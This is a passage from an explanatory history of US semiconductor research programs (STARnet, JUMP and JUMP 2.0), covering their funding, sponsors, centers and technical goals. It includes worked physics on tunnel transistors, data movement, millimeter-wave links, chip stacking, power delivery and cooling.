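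The gate raises and lowers the channel's energy bands. While the channel's conduction band lies above the source's valence band, the channel has no free states at the energies of the source's electrons, and almost no current flows. Once the gate lowers the conduction band enough for the two bands to overlap, tunneling begins. The hot electrons that cause leakage in an ordinary transistor are mostly absent, because their energies would fall inside the source's band gap. The current can therefore rise more than tenfold for every 60 millivolts of gate voltage.

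Tunneling, however, is a poor way to carry a large current. The chance that an electron gets through a barrier is roughly e^(−2κd), where d is the barrier's thickness and κ grows with its height and with the electron's effective mass, the mass it appears to have inside the crystal. Suppose the barrier is 0.2 electron-volts high and the effective mass is one-twentieth of a free electron's mass, which is plausible for a semiconductor with a small gap. An electron then gets through 5 nanometers about 0.6 percent of the time and 10 nanometers about 0.004 percent of the time, so doubling the thickness cuts the current by a factor of more than 150.

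Silicon is especially bad at this because its gap is wide and its electrons must also change momentum to cross it. Indium arsenide and gallium antimonide carry more current, but they are hard to combine with silicon wafers, and their smaller gaps let more current leak when the transistor is off.

Defects cause a separate problem because an electron can hop onto one whose energy lies inside the gap and then, with some help from heat, move into the channel. This leakage starts before the bands overlap and depends on temperature, so it brings back the gradual turn-on that the design was meant to remove. The barrier is also so thin that differences of a few atoms can change the current greatly, but a processor needs billions of transistors that behave almost alike.

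As a result, many tunnel transistors need less than 60 millivolts only over a small range at very low current, while a circuit depends on the average over the whole range from off to on. In 2015 a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara reported in *Nature* a device made of molybdenum disulfide and germanium that averaged 31 millivolts for each tenfold increase in current, over a 10,000-fold range of current. However, the device carried far too little current for a fast processor.

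Before LEAST, another SRC-funded center at Notre Dame, the Midwest Institute for Nanoelectronics Discovery, had worked on the tunnel transistor since 2008. Alan Seabaugh, who directed both centers, told Gilroy in *Notre Dame to be part of $194-million university research center network* that the device had now entered companies' laboratories around the world. Universities were to look for even smaller transistors that ran on even lower voltages, and LEAST's 26 researchers would try new materials and new ways of switching. Seabaugh thought the answer to whether such transistors were possible was "clearly yes". He had just won the center, so some optimism was to be expected, but he also said the researchers still lacked new materials, new fabrication processes and a better understanding of electron transport.

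DARPA's annual reports allow a rough check on his optimism. For fiscal 2014, the agency listed a proof of concept for transistors with an extremely steep turn-on. For fiscal 2016, it listed further devices and designs for small circuits, meant for low-power cameras, pattern recognition and electronics that harvest their own energy. A small current matters less in most of these uses than in a fast processor. In the final year, DARPA still listed the demonstration of low-voltage steep transistors, and of working circuits made from them, as a plan. The agency never published a measured slope in these reports, although the slope was LEAST's main target. C-SPIN's entries look similar, with new magnetic materials in 2016 and more complex circuits planned for 2017.

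### Comparing devices that did not exist yet

The sponsors were funding several possible successors to the silicon transistor, and research groups tend to report the measurement on which their own device does best. A device with a very low switching energy may be slow or need a lot of extra circuitry, and it also has to drive wires.

Wires can account for most of the energy a circuit uses in switching. Suppose a transistor has a capacitance of 0.1 femtofarads and drives a wire 10 micrometers long. At 0.2 picofarads per millimeter, the wire has a capacitance of 2 femtofarads, 20 times as much as the transistor. Replacing the transistor with a device that uses a hundredth of the energy for its own switching, but charges the wire to the same voltage, cuts the total energy by about 5 percent. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 volts to 0.3 instead cuts it by 82 percent. Because a hundredfold improvement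 in a device can save so little energy in a circuit, sponsors needed to know which of the claimed improvements would carry over to circuits.

Dmitri Nikonov and Ian Young of Intel proposed a common test in *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and a Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking* (2013). They took the devices under study in the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, the SRC program that had funded Seabaugh's earlier center, and assumed they all had the same minimum feature size. From the physics of each device, they estimated how long it took to switch and how much energy it used. For each device, they then added the wires and calculated the area, delay and energy of the same circuits, including one that adds two 32-bit numbers.

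Their updated comparison in 2015 covered more devices, the power that circuits use while idle, and larger circuits such as a processor's arithmetic unit. Tunnel transistors remained the leading option for low power. Transistors containing ferroelectric material, which keeps an electric polarization much as a magnet keeps its magnetization, looked attractive because they might switch faster. Spin devices did worse. Switching a magnet with an electric field took less energy than switching it with a current, but either way a magnet typically needs about a nanosecond to reverse, while a transistor switches in picoseconds.

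In 2017, Chenyun Pan and Azad Naeemi of Georgia Tech extended the method to conditions that better suited the slow devices. They divided circuits into many short stages, so that a new calculation could start before the previous one had finished. They also tested a cellular neural network, in which simple units influence their neighbors until the whole grid settles on an answer. Spin devices could outperform CMOS in this kind of network because a magnet can add up several incoming signals and flip when the total is large enough, while CMOS needs many transistors to do the same.

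C-SPIN therefore had a much better chance with new kinds of computing, which DARPA had included among its goals from the start, than with replacing transistors in ordinary processors. For LEAST, the results were encouraging but easy to overrate, because the comparisons used projected devices that were assumed to work as their models predicted. A tunnel transistor with a steep slope and a good current does well in such a comparison, but nobody could yet make billions of them. The method is more useful for ruling devices out than for picking a winner, since a device that loses even on optimistic assumptions is unlikely to do better in a factory.

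### Where the successors stand

SRC's estimate of 10 to 15 years would put commercial use between 2023 and 2028, but the latest manufacturing processes from Intel and TSMC, which entered production in 2025, still use silicon transistors. The gate now surrounds the channel, which brings the turn-on closer to the 60-millivolt limit but not below it.

In 2024 Yanjie Shao, Jesús del Alamo and colleagues at MIT reported a tunnel transistor made from nanowires of gallium antimonide and indium arsenide. It beat the 60-millivolt limit at an operating voltage of 0.3 volts and carried 300 microamperes per micrometer of width, much more than earlier devices of its kind. This is substantial progress on the problem of low current, but making billions of nearly identical nanowires remains difficult, and a processor based on them is very unlikely by 2028.

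Spin has done better in memory than in logic. Several manufacturers sell chips with magnetic memory, which keeps its contents without power, but no company sells a general-purpose processor that computes with spin. Companies were already selling magnetic memory before C-SPIN opened, so the memory's success is weak evidence of the center's contribution.

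## 2018–2022: JUMP and the turn to whole systems

### The end of the shared roadmap

The industry gave up its roadmap while STARnet was still running. HPCwire's *More Doom and Gloom on Moore's Law…Sort of* (2016) recounted a February 2016 report in *Nature* that the industry would use the roadmap's next edition to acknowledge for the first time that Moore's law was nearing its end. Heat had already slowed the doubling of transistors per chip. MIT Technology Review reported that Intel had postponed its next generation of transistors from 2016 to late 2017 and thought silicon transistors could keep shrinking for only another five years. That proved too pessimistic, but new generations did come more slowly and cost more.

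The roadmap's organizers had also begun to look beyond scaling. For the last edition, they replaced 17 working groups with seven teams, listed in Semiconductor Digest. Only one, More Moore, worked mainly on making ordinary transistors smaller. Others studied how to combine different kinds of components or how a system communicates with the outside world.

A shared forecast had suited the industry when every company needed better transistors, which help phone chips and radar chips alike. Once scaling brought smaller gains, companies looked for improvements in circuits and algorithms that would set their own products apart. DARPA's *JUMP* gives this shift as a reason for the new program. The Pentagon wanted more computing power for autonomous systems, electronic warfare and imaging than it expected the old roadmap to deliver.

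This was awkward for a program whose sponsors shared the results. The sponsors needed research on problems that limited many products at once, such as the energy computers use to move data.

The industry listed such problems in SIA and SRC's *Semiconductor Research Opportunities* (2017), which names 14 research areas and recommends that researchers work "with the application in mind". Of the 11 companies that later paid for JUMP, all but Samsung had employees among the contributors. SRC was already building research programs to match the list, according to SIA's *Semiconductor Industry Sets Out Research Needed to Advance Emerging Technologies*, and each of JUMP's six centers corresponds to one of the 14 areas. The companies therefore still had a common agenda, but it was much less precise than the roadmap's tables had been.

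### DARPA's larger program

In 2017 DARPA started the Electronics Resurgence Initiative (ERI), a group of research programs meant to keep electronics improving with or without further scaling. OODA Loop's *The Next Phase of the DARPA Electronics Resurgence Initiative (ERI)* describes it as a five-year, $1.5 billion initiative. By April 2022 DARPA had invested about $2 billion, according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster critical defense technologies* (2022).

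The initiative covered materials and ways of combining them on a chip, computer architectures, and software for designing chips. Jay Lewis listed many of its awards in *ERI Kickoff and Page 3 Team Announcement* in July 2018. One award gave $61 million to an MIT-led team that wanted to manufacture chips with stacked layers of memory and carbon-nanotube transistors. That was more than DARPA gave JUMP in three years, at $18 million a year.

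I-Connect007's *Beyond Scaling* reported that DARPA had announced ERI would complement JUMP, which the agency called the largest university research effort in basic electronics. In fiscal 2019, DARPA moved JUMP into the "Beyond Scaling" budget that paid for ERI. According to DARPA, that budget included $51.1 million for basic research, of which JUMP received $18 million, and $233.6 million for applied research. DARPA's *Advanced Electronics Technologies* lists another $43.3 million for more advanced development. JUMP accounted for about 5.5 percent of the total.

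DARPA chose ERI's teams itself, without needing the agreement of a council of companies. It used some of ERI's money to continue work from the shared centers. Naresh Shanbhag of Illinois, who had directed STARnet's SONIC center, received $8.3 million to build computing into magnetic memory, with GlobalFoundries and Raytheon as partners. Jian-Ping Wang of Minnesota, the former director of C-SPIN, received $0.8 million for faster magnetic memory devices. His spin research had earlier aimed at processors, a more ambitious goal.

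### Who paid

JUMP's centers opened on January 1, 2018. DARPA's *U.S. Electronics Innovation Leaps Forward Via Joint University Microelectronics Program* (2018) gives the expected cost as about $200 million over five years, with DARPA paying about 40 percent and the companies about 60 percent, as in STARnet. The annual total was again about $40 million, but consumer prices had risen by about a quarter since 2006, so $40 million bought about a fifth less than it had then.

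DARPA's share was again slightly less than its budget line, which was now $18 million a year. With 11 companies instead of eight, the average company's contribution fell from $3 million a year to about $2.2 million. The worldwide chip industry spent $56.5 billion on research and development in 2016, according to SIA and SRC. The companies' annual contribution to JUMP was about 0.04 percent of that.

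Half of STARnet's eight companies left and seven new ones joined:

| | Companies |
|---|---|
| Stayed from STARnet | IBM, Intel, Micron, Raytheon |
| Left | Applied Materials, GlobalFoundries, Texas Instruments, United Technologies |
| Joined | Analog Devices, ARM, EMD Performance Materials, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Samsung, TSMC |

Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon are defense contractors. If every company had paid the same amount, these three would have covered about 16 percent of JUMP's cost, and together with the Pentagon they would have covered about 56 percent.

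Four of the new sponsors had foreign owners. TSMC is Taiwanese, Samsung is South Korean, ARM is a British company that then belonged to SoftBank of Japan, and EMD is part of the German company Merck. The program had taken foreign money before, from GlobalFoundries, which an Abu Dhabi state fund owned. But the chip companies had started the program in the 1990s with American competitiveness in mind, and now TSMC and Samsung, two of the three companies still making the most advanced processors, could see its results early. The Pentagon presumably accepted this because TSMC makes chips for American companies such as Apple and Nvidia, which have limited use for results that TSMC cannot put into production.

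Later in 2018, SRC released another $26 million for 24 more projects at 14 universities. Semiconductor Digest's *Semiconductor Research Corporation releases $26M in new research funds* describes JUMP as one of two parts of an SRC effort worth more than $300 million. SRC and two civilian agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Science Foundation, funded the other part, nCORE, which supported more basic work on devices.

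### Four applications and two disciplines

The sponsors called four of the six centers vertical because each worked on everything from devices to software for a particular application. The other two were horizontal, meaning each worked on one technical field that many applications could use.

| Center | Lead university | Type | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-BRIC | Purdue | Vertical | Brain-inspired hardware and algorithms for drones and robots |
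| ComSenTer | UC Santa Barbara | Vertical | Wireless links and imaging at very high frequencies |
| CONIX | Carnegie Mellon | Vertical | Computing inside the network, between sensors and distant data centers |
| CRISP | Virginia | Vertical | Processing inside memory and storage |
| ADA | Michigan | Horizontal | Reusable hardware and software parts that make specialized computers cheaper to design |
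| ASCENT | Notre Dame | Horizontal | New devices, and ways of stacking and connecting chips |

Half of STARnet's centers had developed devices for the other half to use. Under JUMP, the sponsors had teams first work out what a system such as a drone or a wireless network would need, and then look for circuits and devices that could provide it. Only ASCENT worked mainly on devices, but it was the largest center, with researchers from 13 universities. Much of the extra money in 2018 also went to materials and devices, which suggests that the sponsors thought they had cut this work too far.

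C-BRIC's work on spiking neural networks started from an application: recognizing objects from a drone with very little battery power. In a spiking network, each unit sends a brief pulse only when its input is strong enough, so suitable hardware can stay idle much of the time. In 2019 Abhronil Sengupta, Kaushik Roy and colleagues converted a standard image-recognition network to this form and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They tested the network in software, so any energy savings depend on building suitable chips.

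DARPA expected the vertical centers to develop systems that companies and the military could take over in five years and use in the field in ten. This timeline was close to FCRP's and shorter than STARnet's. But DARPA told Congress in its budget request that JUMP would explore applications "beyond the 2030 horizon", more than 12 years away. Different projects could have had different timelines, but DARPA also had good reason to stress distant goals when requesting basic-research money and nearer ones when describing the program to industry. Intel and a Defense Department packaging program later took up some of JUMP's results.

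The sponsors also changed the research partway through. In August 2020, SRC's *JUMP Mid-Program Realignment Solicitation* invited proposals for two-year projects starting in January 2021. Applicants to a vertical center had to explain how they would help meet its "grand challenges", while applicants to a horizontal center had to relate their work to its benchmarks. All applicants had to explain how the results would be useful to SRC's member companies, and the winners would report progress about every six weeks. These requirements would have made it difficult to propose research that might take ten years to become useful.

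### Why moving data costs more than computing

CRISP's researchers wanted to bring processing closer to the data. In an ordinary computer, the processor and main memory are on separate chips, so the computer has to send each number to the processor before using it. *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014), by Mark Horowitz of Stanford, gives widely used estimates of the energy this takes. The estimates are in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule, and apply to chips from around 2010.

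| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Add two 32-bit whole numbers | 0.1 |
| Add two 32-bit numbers with decimal fractions | 0.9 |
| Read 64 bits from a small memory beside the processor | 10 |
| Read 64 bits from a larger memory on the same chip | 100 |
| Read 64 bits from DRAM, the main memory | 1,300 to 2,600 |

Two 32-bit numbers make 64 bits. Fetching them from DRAM therefore takes between 1,400 and 2,900 times as much energy as adding them.

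The wires are part of the reason. Charging 64 of the 10-millimeter wires described earlier takes about 2 picojoules each, or about 128 picojoules in total. That is more than 100 times the energy used by the addition, and it only moves the data within the chip. Smaller transistors hardly reduce this energy.

DRAM itself adds to the energy used. It stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and reading a bit drains the capacitor. To read any bits, the chip has to connect a whole row of capacitors to long wires, amplify the faint signals and then recharge the row, even if the processor needs only a few of those bits. Across the chips of a typical memory module, a row holds about 65,000 bits, a thousand times as many as the 64 in this example.

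Processors reduce the problem by keeping recently used data in small memories nearby. This works well when a program uses the same data many times, but badly when it searches a huge collection and looks at most items only once, as in comparing genomes or tracing connections in a social network.

CRISP's researchers looked at putting small processors inside memory chips, and at stacking memory on top of a processor so that the wires between them are very short. *Fulcrum* (2020), by Marzieh Lenjani, Kevin Skadron and colleagues, describes a design of the first kind. Earlier designs computed on all the bits of a row of memory at once but could do only very simple operations, so they had to open many rows in turn to add 32-bit numbers. Fulcrum opens a row once and passes its numbers, one after another, to a small arithmetic unit beside it. A memory chip has many such units working in parallel.

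In simulations, one stack of this memory ran a set of data-heavy programs 23 times as fast on average as an Nvidia P100, a graphics processor from 2016 with three stacks of ordinary memory. The best case was 76 times as fast. The researchers then compared it with a hypothetical graphics processor that spent time only on moving data. Fulcrum was still 19 times as fast per stack of memory, so most of the gain came from avoiding data movement. Two co-authors, Ameen Akel and Sean Eilert, worked for Micron and had also contributed to the industry's 2017 list of research areas.

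These numbers are impressive, but nobody had built the chip, and the programs suited it. Arithmetic units take up space that could store data, and transistors made by a DRAM process are slower than those in a processor. Programmers also have to arrange their data so that numbers needed together are in the same part of the memory.

For ordinary programs, the possible saving is much smaller than the ratio of 1,400 or more suggests. In 2018, Amirali Boroumand, Onur Mutlu and colleagues measured web browsing, video and other common tasks on consumer devices and found that moving data took 62.7 percent of the energy. Eliminating all of that would still leave 37 percent of the original energy use, an improvement of 2.7 times. Samsung reported a similar gain in 2021 for a commercial memory chip with built-in processors. It said the chip could double a system's performance and cut energy use by more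 than 70 percent. The chip appeared only three years after CRISP opened, so it probably owed more to Samsung's own earlier work than to CRISP.

### Why a 140-gigahertz radio needs many antennas

In August 2017, UCSB (2017) announced that Mark Rodwell and James Buckwalter had won funding for a center for wireless systems at millimeter-wave and terahertz frequencies. Most 5G networks use frequencies of a few gigahertz, where little free spectrum remains. At around 140 gigahertz, a single user can have a band several gigahertz wide, and a wider band carries more data.

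The difficulty is getting enough of the signal to the receiver. In open space, the fraction of the transmitted power that arrives is

received / transmitted = G₁ × G₂ × (λ / 4πd)²

where d is the distance, λ is the wavelength, and G₁ and G₂ are the gains of the two antennas, which measure how strongly each favors one direction. The wavelength is 86 millimeters at 3.5 gigahertz and 2.1 millimeters at 140 gigahertz, 40 times shorter. With antennas of the same gain, the received power is therefore 40 × 40 = 1,600 times lower. A simple antenna is about half a wavelength long, so at 140 gigahertz it is tiny and catches very little of the passing signal.

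If a transmitter sends 0.1 watts at 140 gigahertz to a receiver 100 meters away, and each has a single antenna with a gain of 1, about 0.3 trillionths of a watt arrives. In a band one gigahertz wide, heat produces about 4 trillionths of a watt of unavoidable noise, so the signal is 14 times weaker than the noise.

Adding antennas solves this. If 64 antennas share the same 0.1 watts and send their signals in step, the waves reinforce in one direction, making the signal there 64 times stronger. A receiver with 64 antennas collects 64 times as much power as a single antenna would. Together they raise the received power 4,096 times, to about 300 times the noise, which leaves a comfortable margin for losses and imperfect electronics. The antennas can be half a wavelength apart, so a square of 64 is less than 9 millimeters on a side.

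The resulting beam is only about 13 degrees wide. The transmitter has to steer it toward a moving user by adjusting the timing of each antenna, and a person who walks through the beam may block it. But narrow beams also let a base station send different data to several users on the same frequency at once, a technique called multi-user MIMO (multiple input, multiple output). A station that sent 10 gigabits per second to each of 100 users would carry a terabit per second.

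The array is hard to build because every antenna needs its own electronics in a space about one millimeter square, and at 140 gigahertz a silicon amplifier typically produces only a few milliwatts. In 2020, Ahmed Ahmed, Rodwell and colleagues reported a better amplifier made from indium phosphide, a semiconductor in which electrons move faster than in silicon. It produced about 110 milliwatts with an efficiency of 20.8 percent, a very good result for this frequency. But each amplifier still gives off about 0.4 watts of heat, so putting one behind every antenna would produce more than 30 watts of heat per square centimeter, not far from what a computer processor produces. The team later combined silicon chips and indium phosphide amplifiers in an eight-channel transmitter.

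In June 2021 Samsung and the Santa Barbara researchers demonstrated a complete 140-gigahertz link with 16 channels at each end. It carried 6.2 gigabits per second over 15 meters and could steer its beam, which was strong evidence that the electronics worked together in real time. But 5G equipment at lower frequencies had already reached similar speeds. The case for 140 gigahertz also depends on serving many users at once, and the test used only one link over a short distance. Network companies expect to introduce 6G around 2030, mainly at frequencies below about 15 gigahertz, so a public mobile network at 140 gigahertz is very unlikely by 2028, when DARPA's ten-year period ends.

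## 2023–2026: JUMP 2.0

### A plan in place of the roadmap

For the themes of its fourth program, SRC turned to a document of its own, the *2030 Decadal Plan for Semiconductors*, which it published in full in 2021. The plan names five problems that SRC expected to become acute by 2030. DARPA (2021) listed them when it announced that it would help pay for the new centers:

- sensors and other analog hardware that cannot keep up with demand
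- growing demand for memory and storage
- data growing faster than networks can carry it
- security weaknesses in connected AI systems
- the energy that computing uses

The plan estimated that computing's energy use was doubling about every three years, while world energy production grew by about 2 percent a year. If both trends continued for a decade, computing would use ten times as much energy, and the world would produce only 22 percent more.

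The Decadal Plan gave researchers much less precise guidance than the roadmap had. The roadmap specified, for example, how thin an insulating layer had to be by 2012. The plan called for computing to eventually become a million times more energy-efficient, but did not specify which part of the computer should provide the improvement. It also asked the federal government for an additional $3.4 billion a year for chip research. Like the funding gap of the 1990s, this figure was the industry's own estimate of its needs.

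In December 2021 SRC invited universities to propose centers on seven themes, which it drew from the plan and from the aims of DARPA's Electronics Resurgence Initiative. In its *Joint University Microelectronics Program 2.0 (JUMP 2.0) Research Announcement* (2021), SRC asked for research with a horizon of 8 to 12 years, leading to commercial and military uses between 2030 and 2035. Memory, communication and sensing each got a theme, and energy efficiency was part of most of the others. Security was the only one of the five problems without its own center, although several centers had it as a goal.

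### Seven centers and what they cost

The centers opened in January 2023. SRC's chief executive set out their goals that summer in *JUMP 2.0 Overview* (Younkin, 2023), and the table lists the main ones.

| Center | Lead university | Work | Numerical targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOSYS | Georgia Tech | AI hardware and algorithms that combine neural networks with logic and probability | None |
| CUbiC | Columbia | Wireless and optical links | More than 10 terabits per second at under 1 picojoule per bit |
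| CogniSense | Georgia Tech | Sensors that adjust what they measure | None |
| ACE | Illinois | Computing spread across many machines | 100 times better performance and energy efficiency than computers of 2030 |
| PRISM | UC San Diego | Processing inside memory and storage | None |
| CHIMES | Penn State | Stacking, connecting and packaging chips | 50 kilowatts delivered with over 80 percent efficiency; over 1 kilowatt of heat removed per square centimeter |
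| SUPREME | Cornell | New materials and devices | 10 to 100 times better system performance |

Some of this research continued JUMP's work. PRISM took CRISP's idea of moving computation into memory and extended it to flash storage, which is slower than DRAM but much cheaper. For example, an AI model with a trillion one-byte numbers fills a terabyte. Reading it once over a 10-gigabyte-per-second link takes 100 seconds. If the flash chips had small processors, they could process their parts of the model at the same time and send out only the results.

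CogniSense tries to avoid collecting useless data. The team has 20 researchers from 13 universities, according to the University of Maryland's *Abshire is part of new DARPA/SRC JUMP 2.0 Center*. A radar that takes a billion 12-bit samples per second from each of its 64 antennas produces 768 gigabits per second, most of it about empty sky. A sensor that examined only a tenth of the scene in full detail would produce roughly a tenth of the data, but it could miss something important in the rest.

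Younkin put the program's budget at $245 million over five years. NNCI, a network of university laboratories, reported $230 million. SRC's call had allowed each center $5 million to $7 million a year, depending on progress and available funds. Seven centers at $7 million a year for five years come to $245 million, so Younkin's figure may be the maximum, with actual spending somewhat lower. PRISM has a budget of $35 million, the most the call allowed a center over five years. ACE has $39.6 million, which suggests that its budget includes money from elsewhere.

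Even $245 million was only 18 percent more than the $208 million that Younkin reported for JUMP, while consumer prices rose by more than 20 percent between the midpoints of the two programs. The sponsors also had seven centers to support instead of six, but they kept the teams fairly small. Younkin counted 141 professors at 42 universities in 2023, which works out to about $350,000 a year per professor. STARnet began with about $275,000 per professor, roughly the same amount after inflation.

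DARPA's *JUMP 2.0* page describes more than a dozen chip and defense companies as partners. DARPA did not give the funding split in its JUMP 2.0 announcements. If DARPA still pays 40 percent and the companies 60 percent, as under JUMP, DARPA's share is about $20 million a year and the companies' is $29 million, or at most about $2.3 million each. The average company's contribution would then be close to the average under JUMP.

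SRC and the National Science Foundation also agreed to spend $9.9 million over five years on research places for more than 600 undergraduates, who must be US citizens or permanent residents. The restriction helps the defense contractors among JUMP 2.0's sponsors, since much of their work is open only to citizens.

### Grand challenges and benchmarks

SRC required each team that wanted to build a system to name a grand challenge, a single numerical goal that it would reach before the program ended. Instead of a grand challenge, teams working on technology that many systems could use had to choose a set of benchmarks and track their progress on them.

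The difference makes sense because sponsors can check whether a communication link carries 10 terabits per second without knowing how it works, while a new material may be useful in memory, in radios or in nothing at all. A team committed to one product might drop the material for the wrong reason. Benchmarks also let sponsors see partial progress. But a team can improve one measurement at the expense of another, for example by making a transistor faster but letting it leak more current, so sponsors have to look at all the measurements together.

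Each team also proposed its own goal, which gave it a reason to choose one it could reach or one that nobody could check. Nobody can check ACE's target before the center closes at the end of 2027, because the target is a hundredfold improvement over the computers of 2030. The center's researchers can only compare their designs with a forecast, so the size of the improvement will depend heavily on how pessimistic the forecast is. COCOSYS and CogniSense were supposed to have numerical challenges too, but Younkin listed only general aims for them, such as "seamless human-AI collaboration". He also moved PRISM to the technology group, although the call had classed its theme as a system theme.

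### Ten terabits per second on ten watts

CUbiC's challenge is the clearest of the seven. Its researchers want wireless links between devices and data centers that carry more than 10 terabits per second and use less than a picojoule for each bit. The power at exactly one picojoule is

10¹³ bits per second × 10⁻¹² joules per bit = 10 watts

An LED light bulb uses about as much. At 100 picojoules per bit, the same link would need a kilowatt.

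The link uses only part of the energy needed to move data. By Horowitz's estimates for chips from around 2010, reading from DRAM takes 20 to 40 picojoules per bit. A computer that read 10 terabits per second from such memory would use 200 to 400 watts before it sent any data. Newer memory uses several times less energy, but it would still use more than the link. Meeting CUbiC's target would therefore save a great deal of energy in communication, but it would not make the whole system nearly as efficient as the link.

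A picojoule per bit is extremely hard to achieve with radio. One indium phosphide amplifier from JUMP's wireless center draws about half a watt. At 6.2 gigabits per second, the speed of Samsung's 2021 demonstration, the amplifier alone would use 85 picojoules per bit. At 100 gigabits per second it would still use about 5. CUbiC would need to send far more data through each amplifier or use much weaker signals, which limits the distance.

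Optical links inside a data center are much closer to the goal. In 2025 Stuart Daudlin, Keren Bergman and colleagues reported in *Nature Photonics* that they had bonded an optical chip directly onto an electronic one. The pair carried 800 gigabits per second over 80 channels, and its transmitter and receiver circuits used 0.12 picojoules per bit, not counting the laser. At that rate, thirteen such pairs would carry a little over 10 terabits per second on about 1.2 watts. The result is good evidence for stacking chips, because the short connections between the two chips account for much of the energy saving. It is weaker evidence of what CUbiC added, because Bergman, who directs the center, had a group working on such links for years before it opened.

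### Why chipmakers stack chips

Engineers used to improve computers by putting more on a single chip. However, a manufacturing machine can print a pattern of only about 8.6 square centimeters at a time, and a large chip is more likely to contain a defect. If a factory leaves an average of 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the chance that a chip with area A has no defects is e^(−0.1A). That chance is 45 percent for a chip of 8 square centimeters and 82 percent for one of 2 square centimeters. A company that assembles its processor from four small chips can test each one first and throw away only the bad ones, so it wastes 18 percent of its silicon instead of 55 percent.

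It can also make each part by the process that suits it best, with memory from one factory and radio circuits from another. Engineers call this heterogeneous integration. Under JUMP, one center, ASCENT, had studied both integration and new devices. JUMP 2.0 assigned device research to SUPREME and integration to CHIMES, a sign of how important packaging had become to the sponsors as transistors improved more slowly.

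The disadvantage is that data must now cross from one chip to another. Halving the spacing between connections quadruples the number that fit in a given area. Solder bumps 40 micrometers apart give 625 connections per square millimeter. A spacing of 10 micrometers gives 10,000, and 1 micrometer gives a million. CHIMES aims for connections so dense that several chips behave almost like one.

Solder works poorly for this because neighboring bumps can run together when they melt. Manufacturers increasingly use hybrid bonding instead. They polish two chips until the copper pads on each are almost level with the surrounding insulator, then press the chips together so the insulating surfaces stick. Next, they heat the chips, which makes the copper expand until facing pads join. The surfaces have to be flat to within nanometers and almost perfectly clean. A particle one micrometer high can hold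 the chips apart over an area several millimeters wide and ruin thousands of connections.

Short connections also save energy. The 10-millimeter wire described earlier takes about 2,000 femtojoules to charge to one volt. A 50-micrometer vertical connection with the same capacitance per millimeter would take only about 10 femtojoules. Real connections through silicon need more because only a thin layer of insulation surrounds them, but the saving is still large.

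### Fifty kilowatts in, fifty kilowatts out

Supplying power becomes harder as engineers pack more chips together. CHIMES's target is 50 kilowatts. Nvidia's B200, a large AI processor from 2024, uses about one kilowatt, and a Cerebras computer, whose single processor is made from a whole silicon wafer, uses about 23. The target therefore makes sense only for an assembly at least as big as a wafer.

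Transistors run at around 0.7 volts, so supplying 50 kilowatts at that voltage takes a current of about 71,000 amperes. The power lost in a conductor is the square of the current times the resistance, so a resistance of one millionth of an ohm would waste 5 kilowatts. If the power arrives at 48 volts, the current is about 1,040 amperes, and the same resistance wastes about 1 watt. Engineers therefore bring in power at a high voltage and convert it as close to the transistors as they can.

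Converting the voltage also loses power. Suppose one converter lowers the voltage from 48 to 12 volts with 95 percent efficiency, another lowers it to 0.7 volts with 90 percent efficiency, and the remaining wires lose 5 percent. Then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 81 percent, of the power reaches the transistors. This only just meets the target, even though no step loses more than 10 percent. At 80 percent efficiency, supplying 50 kilowatts to the transistors takes 62.5 kilowatts. The other 12.5 kilowatts become heat, much of it right next to the chips if the converters are there.

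Nearly all of the other 50 kilowatts also turns into heat. Spread over a wafer 30 centimeters across, that heat comes to about 70 watts per square centimeter, close to the average for a B200. The target of more than a kilowatt per square centimeter is for harder cases, such as power amplifiers or tall stacks of processors where the heat from every layer has to leave through the same surface.

Heat crosses a layer only if one side is hotter than the other. The difference in temperature is

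ΔT = q × t / k

where q is the heat flow per unit of area, t is the thickness of the layer and k is its thermal conductivity. A kilowatt per square centimeter is 10 million watts per square meter. The table shows what this means for some typical layers.

| Layer | Thickness (micrometers) | Conductivity (watts per meter per kelvin) | Temperature difference (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 100 | 1,500 | 0.7 |
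| Silicon | 100 | 120 | 8 |
| Silicon dioxide (insulator) | 10 | 1.4 | 71 |
| Polymer filler between soldered chips | 10 | 0.5 | 200 |

Chips generally have to stay below about 100 degrees, so a single layer of polymer a tenth as thick as a sheet of paper would make the target impossible to meet. Hybrid bonding helps because it needs no filler, but each chip in the stack still has its own insulating layers. Researchers can add copper columns that carry heat but no signals, spread the heat sideways with diamond, or pump liquid between the chips. Carrying away 62.5 kilowatts would take a manageable flow of about 45 liters of water per minute, if the water warms by 20 degrees.

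Laboratories had already come close to the heat target, or beaten it, with simpler devices. In 1981 David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease of Stanford cut narrow water channels into silicon and removed 790 watts per square centimeter, with the silicon 71 degrees hotter than the incoming water. A Swiss team reported 1,700 watts per square centimeter in *Nature* in 2020. CHIMES could therefore meet its target without much of an advance if it tested a single layer with nothing on top. Cooling a stack that was also receiving thousands of amperes and exchanging data at full speed would be a much greater advance, because the water channels, power lines and signal connections all compete for the same space.

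### The halfway point and the end of 2027

Besides regular reviews, SRC planned a checkpoint after two and a half years, in mid-2025, that allowed the sponsors to redirect work within the centers and the program without a new competition. JUMP's sponsors had used a similar realignment in 2020 to add two-year projects. DARPA's program page still lists all seven centers with their original lead universities, which suggests that the sponsors closed none of them at the checkpoint.

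Each center has a DARPA program manager as a mentor, who attends the yearly review and looks for ideas that could become new DARPA programs. In May 2026 DARPA turned the Microsystems Technology Office, which had led JUMP 2.0 for the agency, into the Multi X Office, with a broader mission that extends from electronics to materials at the scale of molecules and cells. DARPA's *MXO Office-wide Innovative Solutions Opening* (2026) calls for alternatives to CMOS, domestic tools and supply chains, and new ways to sense, compute and communicate.

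SUPREME's devices would fit these interests well. The general-purpose computing that ACE studies fits less well, and the emphasis on domestic supply chains could be awkward for a program with foreign sponsors. But the office was inviting ideas that its existing programs do not cover, so its list is a poor guide to its view of JUMP 2.0.

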